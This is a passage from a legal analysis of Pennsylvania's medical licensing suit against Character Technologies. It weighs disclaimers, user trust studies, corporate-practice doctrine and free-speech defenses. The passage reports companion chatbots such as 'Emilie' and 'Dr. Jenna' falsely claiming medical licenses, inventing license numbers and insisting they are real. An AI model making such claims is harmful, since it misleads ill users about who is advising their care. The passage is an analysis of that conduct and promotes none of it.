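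A person who managed a patient's antidepressant dose without a license would almost certainly be practicing medicine, because that is treatment. The study is limited because a single researcher ran it, with one conversation per character, and the scenario pushed toward stopping the drug. It can't show what Emilie would have written after 150 messages. But it suggests why the Board's evidence of practice is thin. The chatbots were cautious early on and became less so, and a short investigation might end before that happens.

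The psychiatrist character had also had 4.8 million interactions by mid-January 2026, about a hundred times the Board's figure for Emilie in April. A petition based on a long conversation with that character could have alleged treatment as well as a false title.

### The company's defense

Character Technologies' public statements indicate how it would defend itself. According to *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (Michigan Public, 2026), a company spokesperson told NPR that it had taken "robust steps" to make clear that its characters are fictional, and pointed to the notices in its chats.

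Hengesbach and Winters recorded the wording of two notices. One appears below the text box in every text conversation. It begins "This is A.I. and not a real person," includes the instruction "Treat everything it says as fiction," and ends "What is said should not be relied upon as fact or advice."

The other notice appears at the start of chats with therapist and psychiatrist characters. It reads "This is not a real person or licensed professional", followed by a warning that nothing in the chat is "a substitute for professional advice, diagnosis, or treatment". It disappears once the user starts messaging. The Consumer Federation of America's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2025), the coalition's complaint to state regulators, describes the same behavior. On the most popular therapist character, the warning appeared in smaller type than the description "I'm a licensed CBT therapist"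 (cognitive behavioral therapy, a common form of talk therapy). The site's follow-up emails inviting users back to the chat left out the warning.

It is unclear whether the investigator saw the second notice, which denies any professional license. According to Futurism, the company has said that it adds this notice to characters with words such as "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor" in their names. "Emilie" has such a word only in her profile. If the company's system checked names alone, the investigator would have seen only the general notice about fiction.

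The company can build a serious defense from these facts. Holding oneself forth as a doctor means making a claim, and lines in a story are not the author's claims about the world. Users come to Character.AI to talk with invented people. Emilie's profile describes a doctor and, with the line "You are her patient," gives the reader a part to play. The general notice was presumably on the screen, just below the conversation, when the messages about the license appeared.

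The investigator's conduct supports this defense because he had created his own character before the chat. The petition does not make clear whether he described his symptoms as himself or as that character. If he was speaking as the character, the company could argue that one fictional character had told another that she was a doctor.

The company can also point to its rules, which forbid users to submit content that "seeks to provide medical, legal, financial or tax advice", and argue that it neither wrote Emilie's claim nor wanted anyone to rely on it. But the rule could also count against the company, because Hengesbach and Winters found characters like Emilie easy to locate. Cooley warns that a company's disclaimers may even serve as evidence that it knew the law.

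### The Board's replies

The Board's simplest reply is that the Act does not require anyone to have been deceived, so the Board could win even though the investigator knew he was talking to software. That is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the defense. The company argues that the notice kept the words from being a claim at all, not that users saw through a false one. A court would have to decide what the messages meant to an ordinary user who could see the notice, even if it never asked whether anyone believed them.

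A better reply is that a specific claim can override a general notice. Suppose a fortune teller has a sign that reads "For entertainment only". A customer describes his chest pains and asks whether she is a doctor. She says yes and recites a license number. Most people would not take her answer as part of the entertainment, because he asked a factual question separate from the reading and she answered it as one. The investigator's question about a Pennsylvania license was the same kind of question.

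The company would answer that its notice is much clearer than the fortune teller's sign. The notice states that the user is talking to AI, and a user who accepts that should realize that the "doctor" never went to medical school in London. The disclaimer defense is strongest on this point. It is weaker on the license, because a user might not know that only a human can hold a medical license in Pennsylvania, and could believe that the state had approved an AI system to assess patients, particularly after receiving a license number.

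The messages can also contradict the notice. Hengesbach and Winters report that Character.AI's chatbots may claim to be human when a user asks. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, many participants described companions that insisted they were real. One companion wrote to a user that its existence was not something to believe in but "simply the truth". It is unclear whether a lonely or ill person will believe a fixed line of small print that reads "not a real person" or a long, attentive conversation that suggests otherwise.

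Lawyers who advise technology companies tend to expect that disclaimers will not be a sufficient defense. McDermott's *Character flaw* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, states that disclaimers are "not a safe harbor", particularly where a system claims professional credentials. A shorter comment in Data Privacy and Security Insider takes a similar view of products that offer assessments or give fake license numbers. Both are cautious predictions for clients, and neither cites a Pennsylvania ruling on the question. McDermott infers that disclaimers are weak partly because Pennsylvania sued despite them, but the petition never mentions them, so the suit is little evidence of how the state would answer this defense.

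### Do users believe the notices?

Recent research suggests that such notices have a modest and uneven effect. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested people's responses to paragraphs of advisory information with disclaimers in different positions. Participants generally rated the paragraphs as credible despite the disclaimers, and they trusted medical and wellness content more than financial or AI-generated content. A bold disclaimer at the end had the most influence on average, but the differences between positions were not statistically significant. Moving Character.AI's notice or making it bolder might therefore achieve little.

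*But it sounded confident* is closer to the facts of the case because its participants judged AI-generated medical advice for various symptoms. The researchers varied whether the advice was accurate, how confident it sounded and whether it carried a disclaimer. Accuracy affected trust the most. The disclaimers' effect on willingness to seek a second opinion varied by scenario, and the researchers concluded that disclaimers are not reliable safeguards against over-reliance. People often recognized bad advice without help, which could somewhat favor the company.

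Some evidence favors disclaimers. The literature review in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites studies in which they made users more cautious, but also work suggesting that experienced users are often unaffected by them. The second finding is a problem for Character.AI, whose regular users see the same disclaimer under every chat.

A claimed license may also add some credibility. In the preregistered experiment reported in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible when the researchers attributed it to a licensed human nurse than when they attributed it to AI. The difference was modest, and whether the advice matched people's intuitions mattered more. But the experiment did not test an AI system that claims to hold a license.

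Interviews with users of companion chatbots show that someone can understand the fiction and still respond to it as real. A Replika user quoted in *Digital Companionship* (2025) was deeply attached to his chatbot but clearly separated its "make-believe" world from his own life, much as Character Technologies says its users do. A participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists".

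None of these studies tested the question in the Board's case, which is how people understand a character that claims a medical license above a notice that everything is fiction. The studies make it hard for the company to argue that the notice settles the matter, but they do not prove that the typical user of a character like Emilie believes the character is licensed.

### Spotlight PA's test of other chatbots

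In June 2026, Spotlight PA reporter White repeated the state's investigation on other services, and characters on five sites gave false Pennsylvania license numbers.

One was "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on Talkie with more than 37,000 "connectors". The chatbot replied that the symptoms could come from "suffering from depression" and asked about family history. This reply is closer to a diagnosis than anything the Board quotes from Emilie, although "could" leaves room for doubt. When the reporter asked for credentials, the chatbot claimed five years of medical practice and gave the license number "12345". Some of the other chatbots first said they needed more information and asked further questions, as a doctor would.

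Under the same circumstances, the general-purpose assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Google Gemini did not claim to be licensed. The Consumer Federation of America had reported the same about ChatGPT a year earlier. Large language models therefore do not inevitably make false license claims. How a company trains and instructs its model evidently affects whether it makes such claims, though White's test was too small to show how reliably the assistants would avoid them.

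A Replika character's answers depended heavily on the role the reporter assigned it. When the reporter asked whether it was a doctor, it replied that it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. After the reporter told it that it was a doctor, it supplied a false license number on request and wrote, "Let's focus on getting you feeling better, shall we?"

This helps the fiction defense in Replika's own case, since a user who has just told a chatbot to be a doctor knows they assigned it that role. Emilie's case is different because the character already had the role when the investigator found it by searching for a medical specialty, and nothing in the petition suggests that he told it to claim a license.

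Kindroid, another of the five companies, explained that when a user asks a character set up as a physician for its license number, the model produces plausible text to match the role, "the same way it would invent a fictional case citation". It cannot look anything up in the state's registry. This fits how language models work. The model has learned from its training text that doctors tend to answer such a question with a number, so it generates one that looks suitable without checking whether it is real.

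An invented license number can match a real one by chance, and a model may reproduce a number from its training text. The television station WNEP reported that "the bot" had given its journalists an actual doctor's license number, according to a headline in the Shapiro Administration's collection of press coverage. It is unclear from the headline whether the bot was Emilie.

Kindroid's explanation may hurt the industry as much as it helps. It supports the argument that nobody set out to lie, but the bans on unlicensed practice do not mention intent. It also shows that the false license numbers are predictable, so a company that knows its model will invent them for any character cast as a doctor would struggle to call them a surprise.

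### An actor, an assistant and an honest character

An actor who plays a psychiatrist on television is not holding himself forth as one, because viewers are watching a story about somebody else's illness and cannot ask him about their own. The answer is less clear in immersive theater, where performers talk to audience members. Suppose a performer in a white coat takes a visitor aside and listens to her describe her real depression. She asks whether he is really a doctor, and he says he is licensed in Pennsylvania. He has given a false answer to a sincere question about her own care, even if he says he was only staying in character.

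Emilie resembles the second performer more than the first. The company's best response is that its notice stays in view throughout, while a visitor to such a show would have seen one only at the door. The Act has no test for when a performance ends, so it is little help in deciding the matter. Whether the Constitution protects such role-play is a separate question.

Suppose a user lists the investigator's symptoms to a general assistant, and it replies, "This sounds like depression, and a doctor might consider an antidepressant." The assistant hasn't claimed a title or license, so nobody has held forth as authorized to practice medicine. But it may have come closer to diagnosis, and so to practicing medicine, than Emilie did.

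If a court held that mentioning depression in response to symptoms amounts to practicing medicine, the ruling could apply to every general-purpose chatbot that discusses health, and perhaps to search engines too. The Board therefore has good reason to base its case on the chatbot's claim to hold a license, and a court has good reason to rule narrowly. Accuracy is a real concern. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White that a study she co-authored found common models' diagnoses accurate about 76% of the time, an error rate more than double the average physician's. But the Act's ban on unlicensed practice does not depend on accuracy.

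Plaintiffs have so far challenged general assistants on other grounds. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 under consumer protection law, alleging that the company's promotion of ChatGPT led people to think it could diagnose medical conditions, according to McDermott. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor has sued the company in California, alleging that ChatGPT's advice caused him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. These suits concern what the company promised or how the advice affected someone, but the Board's case requires neither a promise nor an injury.

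Suppose, finally, that Emilie's profile still read "Doctor of psychiatry", but the chatbot had answered the investigator, "No, I'm a fictional character, and I'm not licensed anywhere." The Act forbids holding forth "as authorized to practice", and this answer denies any authorization. In the Goslin case, the Board similarly found that a midwife who was open about lacking a nurse-midwife's license had not held herself out as a doctor.

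Even if the character denied having a license, people who saw only the profile would still see the title, and the Board could argue that the title alone violates the Act. If the character went on to manage someone's medication, the denial would not be a defense to a charge of practicing medicine. But a denial in the conversation would help the company more than the notice below the conversation, because it would answer the user's question when he asked.

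A chatbot may claim a license even when its character description says it has none. For its 2025 complaint, the Consumer Federation of America created a "Trauma therapist" character on Character.AI and specified in its description that the provider was unlicensed. A tester then told the chatbot they were glad to have found a licensed therapist and asked for license numbers and states. The chatbot claimed a North Carolina license and gave the number 5255, which matched nobody in the state social work board's online directory. The question was leading, and this was a single conversation. Still, the false claim contradicted the character's description, so the company could not defend it as faithful role-play.

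## Who is the practitioner: the chatbot, the company or the user who wrote the character?

If anyone practiced medicine in the conversation with Emilie, it was probably Character Technologies. The chatbot is not a "person" under Pennsylvania law, so it cannot violate the Act, and nothing suggests that the user who wrote Emilie's profile also wrote the claim to a Pennsylvania license. But the company is responsible only if the chatbot's words count as the company's own conduct, and the Board has not yet explained why they should.

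### How the petition describes the wrongdoer

Character Technologies is the only respondent, but the Pennsylvania Department of State attributes the wrongdoing sometimes to the company and sometimes to the character.

| Paragraph | Allegation | Who does the forbidden thing | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | The company practices medicine "by allowing" a character to pose as a doctor | The character, with the company's permission | Someone behind the character violates the Act, and the Act forbids allowing it |
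| 33 | The company practices "through the use of" its AI system | The company | The system's output counts as the company's own conduct |
| 34 | The character "purports to hold a license" | The character | Software can violate the Act, or its claim counts as the company's |
| 35 and 36 | "Holding oneself out" by a title or false license number is unauthorized practice | Nobody named | The company held itself out, though the license was supposedly Emilie's |
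| 37 | The company has no Pennsylvania medical license | The company | A company can violate the Act by lacking a license it could never get |

A plaintiff may describe the same events in several ways, and the Board could ask to amend its petition, but the descriptions in paragraphs 16 and 33 would lead to different trials. Under paragraph 16, the company resembles a landlord whose tenant runs an illegal clinic, so the Board would have to identify someone else as the practitioner, whereas under paragraph 33 the company runs the clinic itself.

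An essay on the case for the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard, also shifts between these descriptions. *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, by Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen, first calls the chatbot the alleged "practitioner" and later "the means through which a corporation unlawfully practices medicine". The later description fits the law better because of how Pennsylvania defines a person.

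### Who counts as a "person"

Section 422.10 applies to any "person other than a medical doctor", and section 422.38 to "any person" without a license. The Act's definitions, as FindLaw reproduces them, do not include "person".

Pennsylvania's Statutory Construction Act, a general law on how to read the state's statutes, supplies the missing definitions in 1 Pa.C.S. § 1991, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces. "Person" includes natural persons (human beings), corporations, partnerships, limited liability companies, trusts and several other kinds of organization. "Individual" means only a natural person. Both definitions apply to any statute enacted since September 1, 1937, "unless the context clearly indicates otherwise".

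The legislature amended the definition of "person" in 1992 and 1994, according to the notes in the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Definitions* (2010). The Medical Practice Act is older than those amendments, but that would help the company little, because the current definition expressly covers statutes going back to 1937.

Character Technologies is a Delaware corporation, so it is a person unless the context of the Medical Practice Act clearly shows otherwise. The company's best evidence that it is not a person is the Act's criminal provision in the Pennsylvania Statutes, which punishes "any person, or the responsible officer or employee of any corporation or partnership", who violates the Act. This wording suggests that the drafters thought of a person as someone acting alone and treated corporations separately, by punishing their responsible staff.

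The Board could answer that the drafters mentioned officers and employees because a corporation cannot go to prison. The same words also show that the legislature expected violations to occur inside companies. An officer is a natural person and so already a "person", which makes the extra words redundant on either reading, and they prove little about what "person" means.

The Act's wording elsewhere mostly favors the Board. It defines a medical doctor, a midwife and a physician assistant each as an "individual", which suggests that the drafters used this narrower word when they meant only human beings. However, it also calls a licensed athletic trainer "a person" and describes a technician as a person with training, education or experience. The company could cite these entries, but a few loose uses of the word are far from enough to show a context that "clearly" excludes corporations.

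When the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania announced the suit, it said the Act forbids any "individual or entity" to hold itself out as a licensed professional without a license. The paraphrase is fair if the general definition applies, but the words "individual or entity" aren't in the Act, so they add nothing to the Board's argument. In the same release, Al Schmidt, who heads the Department of State, promised action against unlawful practices "whether they come from individuals or emerging technologies", but the Act applies to an emerging technology only through a person responsible for it.

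The definition of "person" uses the word "includes", so its list may not be complete. But everything on the list is a human being or an arrangement that people manage, such as an estate with an executor, so software doesn't belong with them. The Statutory Construction Act defines machines as objects. An aircraft, for example, is a "contrivance". A chatbot also has no money to pay a fine and can't obey a court order unless somebody changes its software.

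It is hard even to say which piece of software would be the wrongdoer. Emilie is only a name and a description, and the language model that writes its replies also writes those of millions of other characters. Paragraph 34 of the petition alleges that the character claims to hold a license. That allegation therefore does not describe a violation on its own and can only be evidence against a person.

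Ryan Wesley Brown, a lawyer at Duane Morris, sees the suit as a sign that the law is moving further than this. He writes in *No AI Law, No Problem* that licensing laws define "who, and now potentially what" may give medical advice. This is a reasonable warning for companies that sell medical chatbots, because regulators are willing to sue over what a chatbot says, but it is too broad a reading of the Pennsylvania statute.

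### A license no company can get

Paragraph 37 of the petition alleges that the company has no medical license. This is the easiest allegation to prove, but it is an odd one to make against a corporation, because no company could get a license. Only an individual can be a medical doctor under the Act, and the section on qualifications, the Pennsylvania Statutes' *License to practice medicine and surgery* (1985), also requires a degree from a medical college.

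The company could use this to argue that the Act regulates only those who could qualify for a license. Section 422.38 offers some support, since it directs a court to stop a violator from practicing "unless and until he has been duly licensed", which suggests that a violator is someone who could obtain a license.

The Board can reply that a law reserving work for qualified people excludes everyone else, including those who could never qualify. A ten-year-old can't get a driver's license, for example, but he still isn't allowed to drive without one. The company's reading would also give an unlicensed healer a reason to incorporate, because the Board could then pursue him personally but not the business that sold his treatments.

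In 1938 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania treated a corporation's inability to qualify for the license it needed as a reason to forbid it from practicing.

### The department store that practiced optometry

Gimbel Brothers ran a department store in Philadelphia and leased part of it to a partnership called J. Diamond, which examined customers' eyes and sold them glasses. The partnership hired and paid licensed optometrists. But the sign outside read "Gimbel Brothers' Optical Department", the bills and advertisements carried the store's name, and the store received the fees and could dismiss the staff. A group of optometrists asked a court to stop Gimbel from practicing optometry.

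The trial judge ordered the store not to practice optometry or hold itself out as an optometrist "by advertisement, sign or otherwise". But he refused to stop it from employing licensed optometrists, which he thought the law allowed. The optometrists suing the store appealed. They argued that the store's control over its staff made them its agents, and that a corporation with no right to practice could not practice through agents.

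The Supreme Court agreed in *Neill v. Gimbel Brothers*. It widened the order to bar the store from practicing optometry "directly or indirectly" and from employing optometrists to examine its customers. Justice Schaffer wrote the opinion, and one justice dissented.

The court relied heavily on a Massachusetts decision from the year before, which reasoned that a corporation "cannot possess the personal qualities required of a practitioner". The Massachusetts judges worried that an employed professional would owe loyalty to the employer first and the patient second. Schaffer added a related commercial concern, because the store profited from selling glasses and the optometrists' prescriptions determined how many it sold.

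Lawyers call the resulting rule the corporate practice of medicine doctrine. *Medical, Inc*, Chase Boss's history of the doctrine for Duquesne University's law school, reports that the Supreme Court extended it to medical doctors in 1948, in *Palmer v. O'Hara*, and to dentists in 1953. The state enforces it through criminal prosecutions or civil suits by licensing boards, and licensed practitioners have sometimes won court orders of their own. *The Corporate Practice of Medicine*, a note to clients from the law firm Lamb McErlane, says that no court had overruled or modified *Neill* in the 82 years after the decision.

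Both Boss and Lamb McErlane write that the Medical Practice Act codified the rule, and Boss cites section 422.10. That section doesn't mention corporations or employment, so it can contain the rule only if a corporation is a "person other than a medical doctor". The standard account of Pennsylvania law therefore assumes the reading of "person" that the Board needs.

The rule has large exceptions. Hospitals can employ doctors, for example, because the state's health facilities law lets a practitioner work for a facility or provider "established to provide health care" (FindLaw, *Employment of health care practitioners*). The Pennsylvania Code's *Professional corporations* also lets doctors form professional corporations with certain other licensed practitioners. Investors who don't qualify often use a management company instead. Stevens & Lee's *PA's Corporate Practice of Medicine Doctrine*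 explains that such a company handles a practice's administration for a fee, while licensed professionals own the practice.

None of these exceptions fits Character Technologies, which presents its product as entertainment and has no doctor behind Emilie. The exceptions are also indirect evidence that the general ban covers corporations. If a corporation could never practice medicine unlawfully, the legislature would have had less reason to protect doctors who work for one.

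### What the rule does for each side

The *Neill* decision helps the Board because it shows that a Pennsylvania court can find a corporation guilty of practicing a profession through others, even though the corporation cannot physically practice it. The decision also left in place an order against a corporation for holding itself out, similar to the order the Board wants here.

The Board could also argue that its case is easier than the optometrists' was, because Gimbel's customers saw a licensed professional. If a store practices optometry when its qualified employee tests someone's eyes, it would be strange if a company did not practice medicine when its unlicensed system diagnosed someone.

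But *Neill* was about control over human professionals whose work was plainly optometry, so the court only had to decide whose practice it was. In the Emilie case, it is unclear whether anyone practiced medicine at all. The reasons for the rule also fit this case poorly, because Emilie's replies involved no doctor whose judgment the company could corrupt or whose loyalty it could divide. Finally, the store in *Neill* had put its own name on the sign, while Character Technologies has not advertised Emilie as its psychiatrist, at least on the facts in the petition.

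The company could also contrast the Medical Practice Act, which mentions only a "person", with the state optometry board's rule on unlawful practice. That rule, in the Pennsylvania Code's *General*, expressly forbids unlicensed "corporations, lay firms and individuals" to practice. But a different agency wrote that rule and may have been restating *Neill* for optometrists. The legislature had no need to list corporations in the Act because a general definition of "person" already covered them.

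Boss thinks the traditional rule is out of date because it looks at who formally owns a practice, while insurers and technology companies influence doctors in other ways. He would instead ask whether a corporation influences or dictates clinical decisions, directly or indirectly. No Pennsylvania court appears to have adopted this test. An AI company would fare badly under it, because the company trains and runs the system that produces the answers and so has more control over them than Gimbel had over its optometrists.

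The rule would probably also prevent the company from solving the problem by hiring a Pennsylvania psychiatrist to read and correct Emilie's messages. The psychiatrist could lawfully practice medicine, but a company that controlled the work and collected the fees would be in much the same position as Gimbel Brothers. It would probably have to become a genuine health care provider or leave the practice to a firm owned by doctors. Even then, a claim that Emilie personally held a license would be false.

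### Are the chatbot's words the company's words?

Under *Neill*, a corporation can practice unlawfully through people it controls, but the Board still has to connect the company to text that no employee wrote. Security Boulevard's *Is My Robot Licensed to Practice Medicine?*, a commentary on the suit, notes that "there may be no human 'speaker'" and that laws on unlicensed practice have traditionally targeted people, or corporations acting through employees.

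The most direct answer is that the company is the speaker. If a bank's computer sends a customer a letter saying her mortgage is paid off, the letter is the bank's even if no employee wrote or read it, because the bank set up the system that produced and sent it. Likewise, Character Technologies' own system produced Emilie's replies and delivered them to the investigator, and the Board refers to "Respondent's LLM".

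The company would object that the bank wrote the template and decided to send customers letters about their mortgages, whereas nobody at Character Technologies seems to have decided that Emilie should claim a Pennsylvania license. The model produced the claim because it fitted the role and the question. On this view, the license number is more like a database error that puts "M.D." after a nurse's name, which may not be holding forth.

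The strength of this objection depends on what the company knew. A company may not expect a database error the first time it happens, but the Consumer Federation of America had reported invented license numbers on this site in 2025. A company has more trouble disowning a false claim if it keeps running the system after learning that the system makes that claim. The Act does not expressly require knowledge, but the Board, which has not alleged it so far, would strengthen its case by doing so.

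Even if the words count as the company's, the license claimed in them is Emilie's, not the company's. The Board writes of holding "oneself" out, and in ordinary English a person who "holds forth as authorized to practice" is talking about his own authority. Character Technologies could argue that it never called itself a doctor, and that no reader would take Emilie's claim to have attended medical school in London as a claim about a software company.

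This argument is weaker than it sounds, as a comparison with pen names shows. Suppose a man with no medical training answers letters from sick people and signs them "Dr. Jane Smith, licensed in Pennsylvania". He can't defend himself by saying that he claimed nothing about himself and that Smith does not exist, because he wrote the letters and Smith is the name he used. In the same way, if Emilie's messages are the company's, Emilie is a name under which the company writes.

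The comparison is imperfect because the letter writer means to deceive and his readers have no warning. Character.AI shows users a notice under every conversation saying that Emilie is fictional, so the company is at least partly open about the pen name. This again raises the question of whether a statement by a character labeled as fictional counts as a claim at all. But if a court decides that it does, the company cannot avoid responsibility simply because the license supposedly belonged to Emilie.

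Calling the chatbot the company's instrument is simpler than calling it the company's agent, and it reaches the same result. A person who sets a trap is responsible for it even though the trap is not his agent. The Board might prefer the term "agent", since *Neill* used that language about the optometrists, but in law an agent is normally someone who agrees to act for another person, and software is not a person and does not agree to anything.

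Character Technologies could also present itself as the maker of a tool. Security Boulevard points out that the law has long treated medical software this way, and that neither a dictation program that types up a doctor's notes nor a medical search engine is practicing medicine. The maker of a home blood pressure monitor isn't practicing medicine either, even though the patient uses the device without a doctor.

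This is a good defense to a charge of diagnosing or treating people. It would protect much useful software, and the Board has little evidence of diagnosis. It is a poor defense to a charge of holding forth, because a chatbot, unlike a blood pressure monitor, can tell users that it is licensed in Pennsylvania. Security Boulevard suggests that liability may depend less on the technology than on how a company markets and deploys it and how people rely on it.

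The tool defense also leaves open who was using the tool. When a doctor uses dictation software, the doctor is the practitioner. The only human in the Emilie conversation was the investigator, who was playing the patient. He cannot sensibly have practiced medicine on himself or held himself forth as a licensed psychiatrist to himself. If the company was only a toolmaker, the only other candidate is the person who wrote Emilie's profile.

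The Board's best approach is to treat the company as the speaker, which paragraph 33 comes closest to doing. This doesn't require a second wrongdoer or require the court to treat software as a person. It doesn't settle whether the company is also the author of the messages under Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content.

### Does the Act forbid allowing or aiding?

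Paragraph 16, which accuses the company of "allowing" a character to pose as a doctor, has less support in the Act's text. Neither section 422.10 nor section 422.38 forbids allowing, hosting or assisting someone else's unlicensed practice.

Section 422.41 of the Act, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets the Board discipline a practitioner for "knowingly aiding, assisting, procuring or advising any unlicensed person" to practice a profession unlawfully, or for knowingly maintaining a professional association with someone who is violating the Act. The clause doesn't apply to Character Technologies, because it covers only a "board-regulated practitioner", meaning a medical doctor, a member of one of five other professions such as midwifery, or an applicant for a license or certificate from the Board.

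The clause therefore weakens the Board's "allowing" theory. It shows that the legislature considered people who help unlicensed practitioners, chose to discipline only those the Board already regulates, and required proof that they acted knowingly. The Board alleges no such knowledge. A prosecutor might use the general criminal law on accomplices, but that normally requires an intention to help commit the crime, and the Board's suit is civil.

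The company also cannot have allowed unlawful practice unless a person practiced unlawfully. The character is not a person, and the Board does not accuse the user who wrote its profile, or any other user, of wrongdoing.

A court need not read paragraph 16 so strictly. "Allowing an AI system character to engage in conversations" may be a loose way of describing a company that runs the system and lets the public use it. If so, paragraph 16 alleges the same thing as paragraph 33 in weaker words. But the wording still lets the company present itself as a passive host.

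### The user who wrote Emilie's profile

Brown and other lawyers who have written about the case call Emilie a "user-created" character, but the petition does not identify the creator. If an employee of Character Technologies wrote the profile, the company would be directly responsible for the words "Doctor of psychiatry", and the Board would have a much easier case on the use of a title.

If a member of the public wrote the character, that user is a person under the Act and, like the company, presumably has no Pennsylvania medical license. The user also chose the title and cast the reader as the patient. But the user does not seem to have claimed to be a doctor. The profile describes Emilie, and a novelist who writes "Emilie was a doctor of psychiatry" has not held herself forth as a doctor. The profile also doesn't mention a license or Pennsylvania, and its author probably took no part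 in the investigator's conversation.

The pen name comparison supports a weaker case against the user than against the company. The man who signs his letters "Dr. Jane Smith" writes every answer himself, whereas Emilie's creator may have written two short sentences and never looked at the character again. The company's model supplied the credentials, unless the creator wrote some of them in a part of the description that the petition does not quote.

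A different user could easily violate the Act. For example, a man selling herbal pills might create "Dr. Emilie", tell the model always to claim a Pennsylvania license, supply a license number, and have the character recommend his pills to anyone who mentions feeling sad. He would be using the chatbot much as J. A. Seibert used the sign outside his office in Philadelphia, because he intends sick people to believe the claim and profits when they do. The company would then have its strongest argument that it only made the tool, but the Act does not limit a violation to one wrongdoer, and the Board could try to sue them both.

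White's test of other services included a third arrangement, in which he wrote the doctor's description himself. He was both the creator and the patient, so the creator deceived nobody. If a chatbot then gave a false license number, the only possible violator was the company that ran it.

The clause on aiding covers neither the company nor an ordinary user, but it could cover a user who is a Pennsylvania doctor. The Board could in theory discipline a doctor who knowingly helped an unlicensed company practice medicine by writing a psychiatrist character for it, provided that the company's conduct was itself unlawful practice. The state's task force is looking into licensed professionals who use companion chatbots improperly, so the Board may eventually have to consider such a case.

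Suing users would also achieve little. Their accounts may not show who or where they are, and many must live outside Pennsylvania. An order against Emilie's creator might remove one profile, but the same model would still generate replies for the large number of other characters the investigator found by searching for "psychiatry". Only the company can change how the model responds when someone asks a character whether it has a license.

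## Could the First Amendment or Section 230 defeat the claim?

Neither defense is likely to defeat a case limited to the chatbot's false claim that it holds a Pennsylvania license. The First Amendment gives weak protection to a false credential that a patient would believe. Section 230 covers only other people's content, so it probably does not protect text that the company's own model generated. Both defenses are stronger against other parts of the petition.

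Character Technologies could raise either defense against the Board, but no known filing shows that it has. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget predicted that the company would cite Section 230. It has relied on the First Amendment before, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida after her teenage son killed himself. She alleged that his conversations with a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones* had led to his death. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, a commentary from the think tank AEI, the company argued that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product liability suits against media companies over harmful speech. It also argued that a ruling for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive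 the chatbots' speech.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as Courthouse News quotes her order. The company had compared its chatbots to other media that the First Amendment protects. Conway thought the comparison was incomplete because the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

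Conway declined to rule that the output of large language models is speech. Courthouse News also overstated this part of her order, reporting that she had said the models "are not speech". Goldman, a law professor who blogs about internet law, points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the heading of this part includes the words "at this stage". Conway also let the company assert its users' right to receive the output, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. Goldman found the company's own role in this argument unclear, since it was not claiming to be the publisher.

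A defendant in federal court usually needs permission to appeal such an order before trial. In June 2025, the digital rights groups CDT and EFF asked Conway to allow an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The free speech group FIRE complains in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that she performed "only a cursory analysis" of the First Amendment. The parties settled before any appeals court ruled, so the order binds no other judge.

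Litigants still dispute this question. In October 2026, a widow told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her lawsuit. She alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

The Board would be unwise to rely on *Garcia*. If Pennsylvania banned chatbots from criticizing the governor, few judges would accept that the ban restricted no speech merely because a model composed the sentences. The state would be suppressing words because of their meaning, which is also why the Board objects to Emilie's words.

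It would also be awkward for the Board to argue that Emilie's messages are not speech, because its best argument is that they are the company's claim to be authorized to practice medicine. A cautious court could avoid the problem by assuming that the messages are speech and asking whether the state may forbid them anyway.

### Does a medical licensing law regulate speech?

States have often defended licensing laws as rules about professional conduct that affect speech only incidentally, but the Supreme Court has made that defense much harder.

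In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), California defended a law requiring crisis pregnancy centers to make certain statements to their clients by arguing that "professional speech" deserves less protection than other speech. The Supreme Court disagreed. It recognized lighter review for only two kinds of laws affecting professionals' speech, those that require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech and those that regulate conduct and incidentally affect speech. The second kind includes requiring a surgeon to explain the risks before operating, because operating without consent would be an assault.

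The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), decided a month before the Board sued. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado, offers only talk therapy. Colorado prohibited counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor's gender transition. The lower courts treated the law as a rule about professional conduct.

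The Court reversed by eight votes to one and sent the case back for more rigorous review. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Chiles's speech did not become conduct "just because the State may call it that". A law restricts speech incidentally if it targets words closely tied to some separate unlawful act, or if it restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the message. A ban on outdoor fires, for example, may stop a protester from burning a flag. Colorado's law did neither, and it allowed one viewpoint while forbidding another.

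Like Chiles, Emilie offered only words. The Board therefore probably cannot avoid the First Amendment by calling the conversation "the practice of medicine".

But the Medical Practice Act, unlike Colorado's law, does not favor one side of a medical debate. It forbids an unlicensed healer to treat a patient by recommending antidepressants or by advising against them. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately in *Chiles* that a law restricting a subject without favoring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". The majority also noted that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession, which is what the Act does.

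### The telemedicine case

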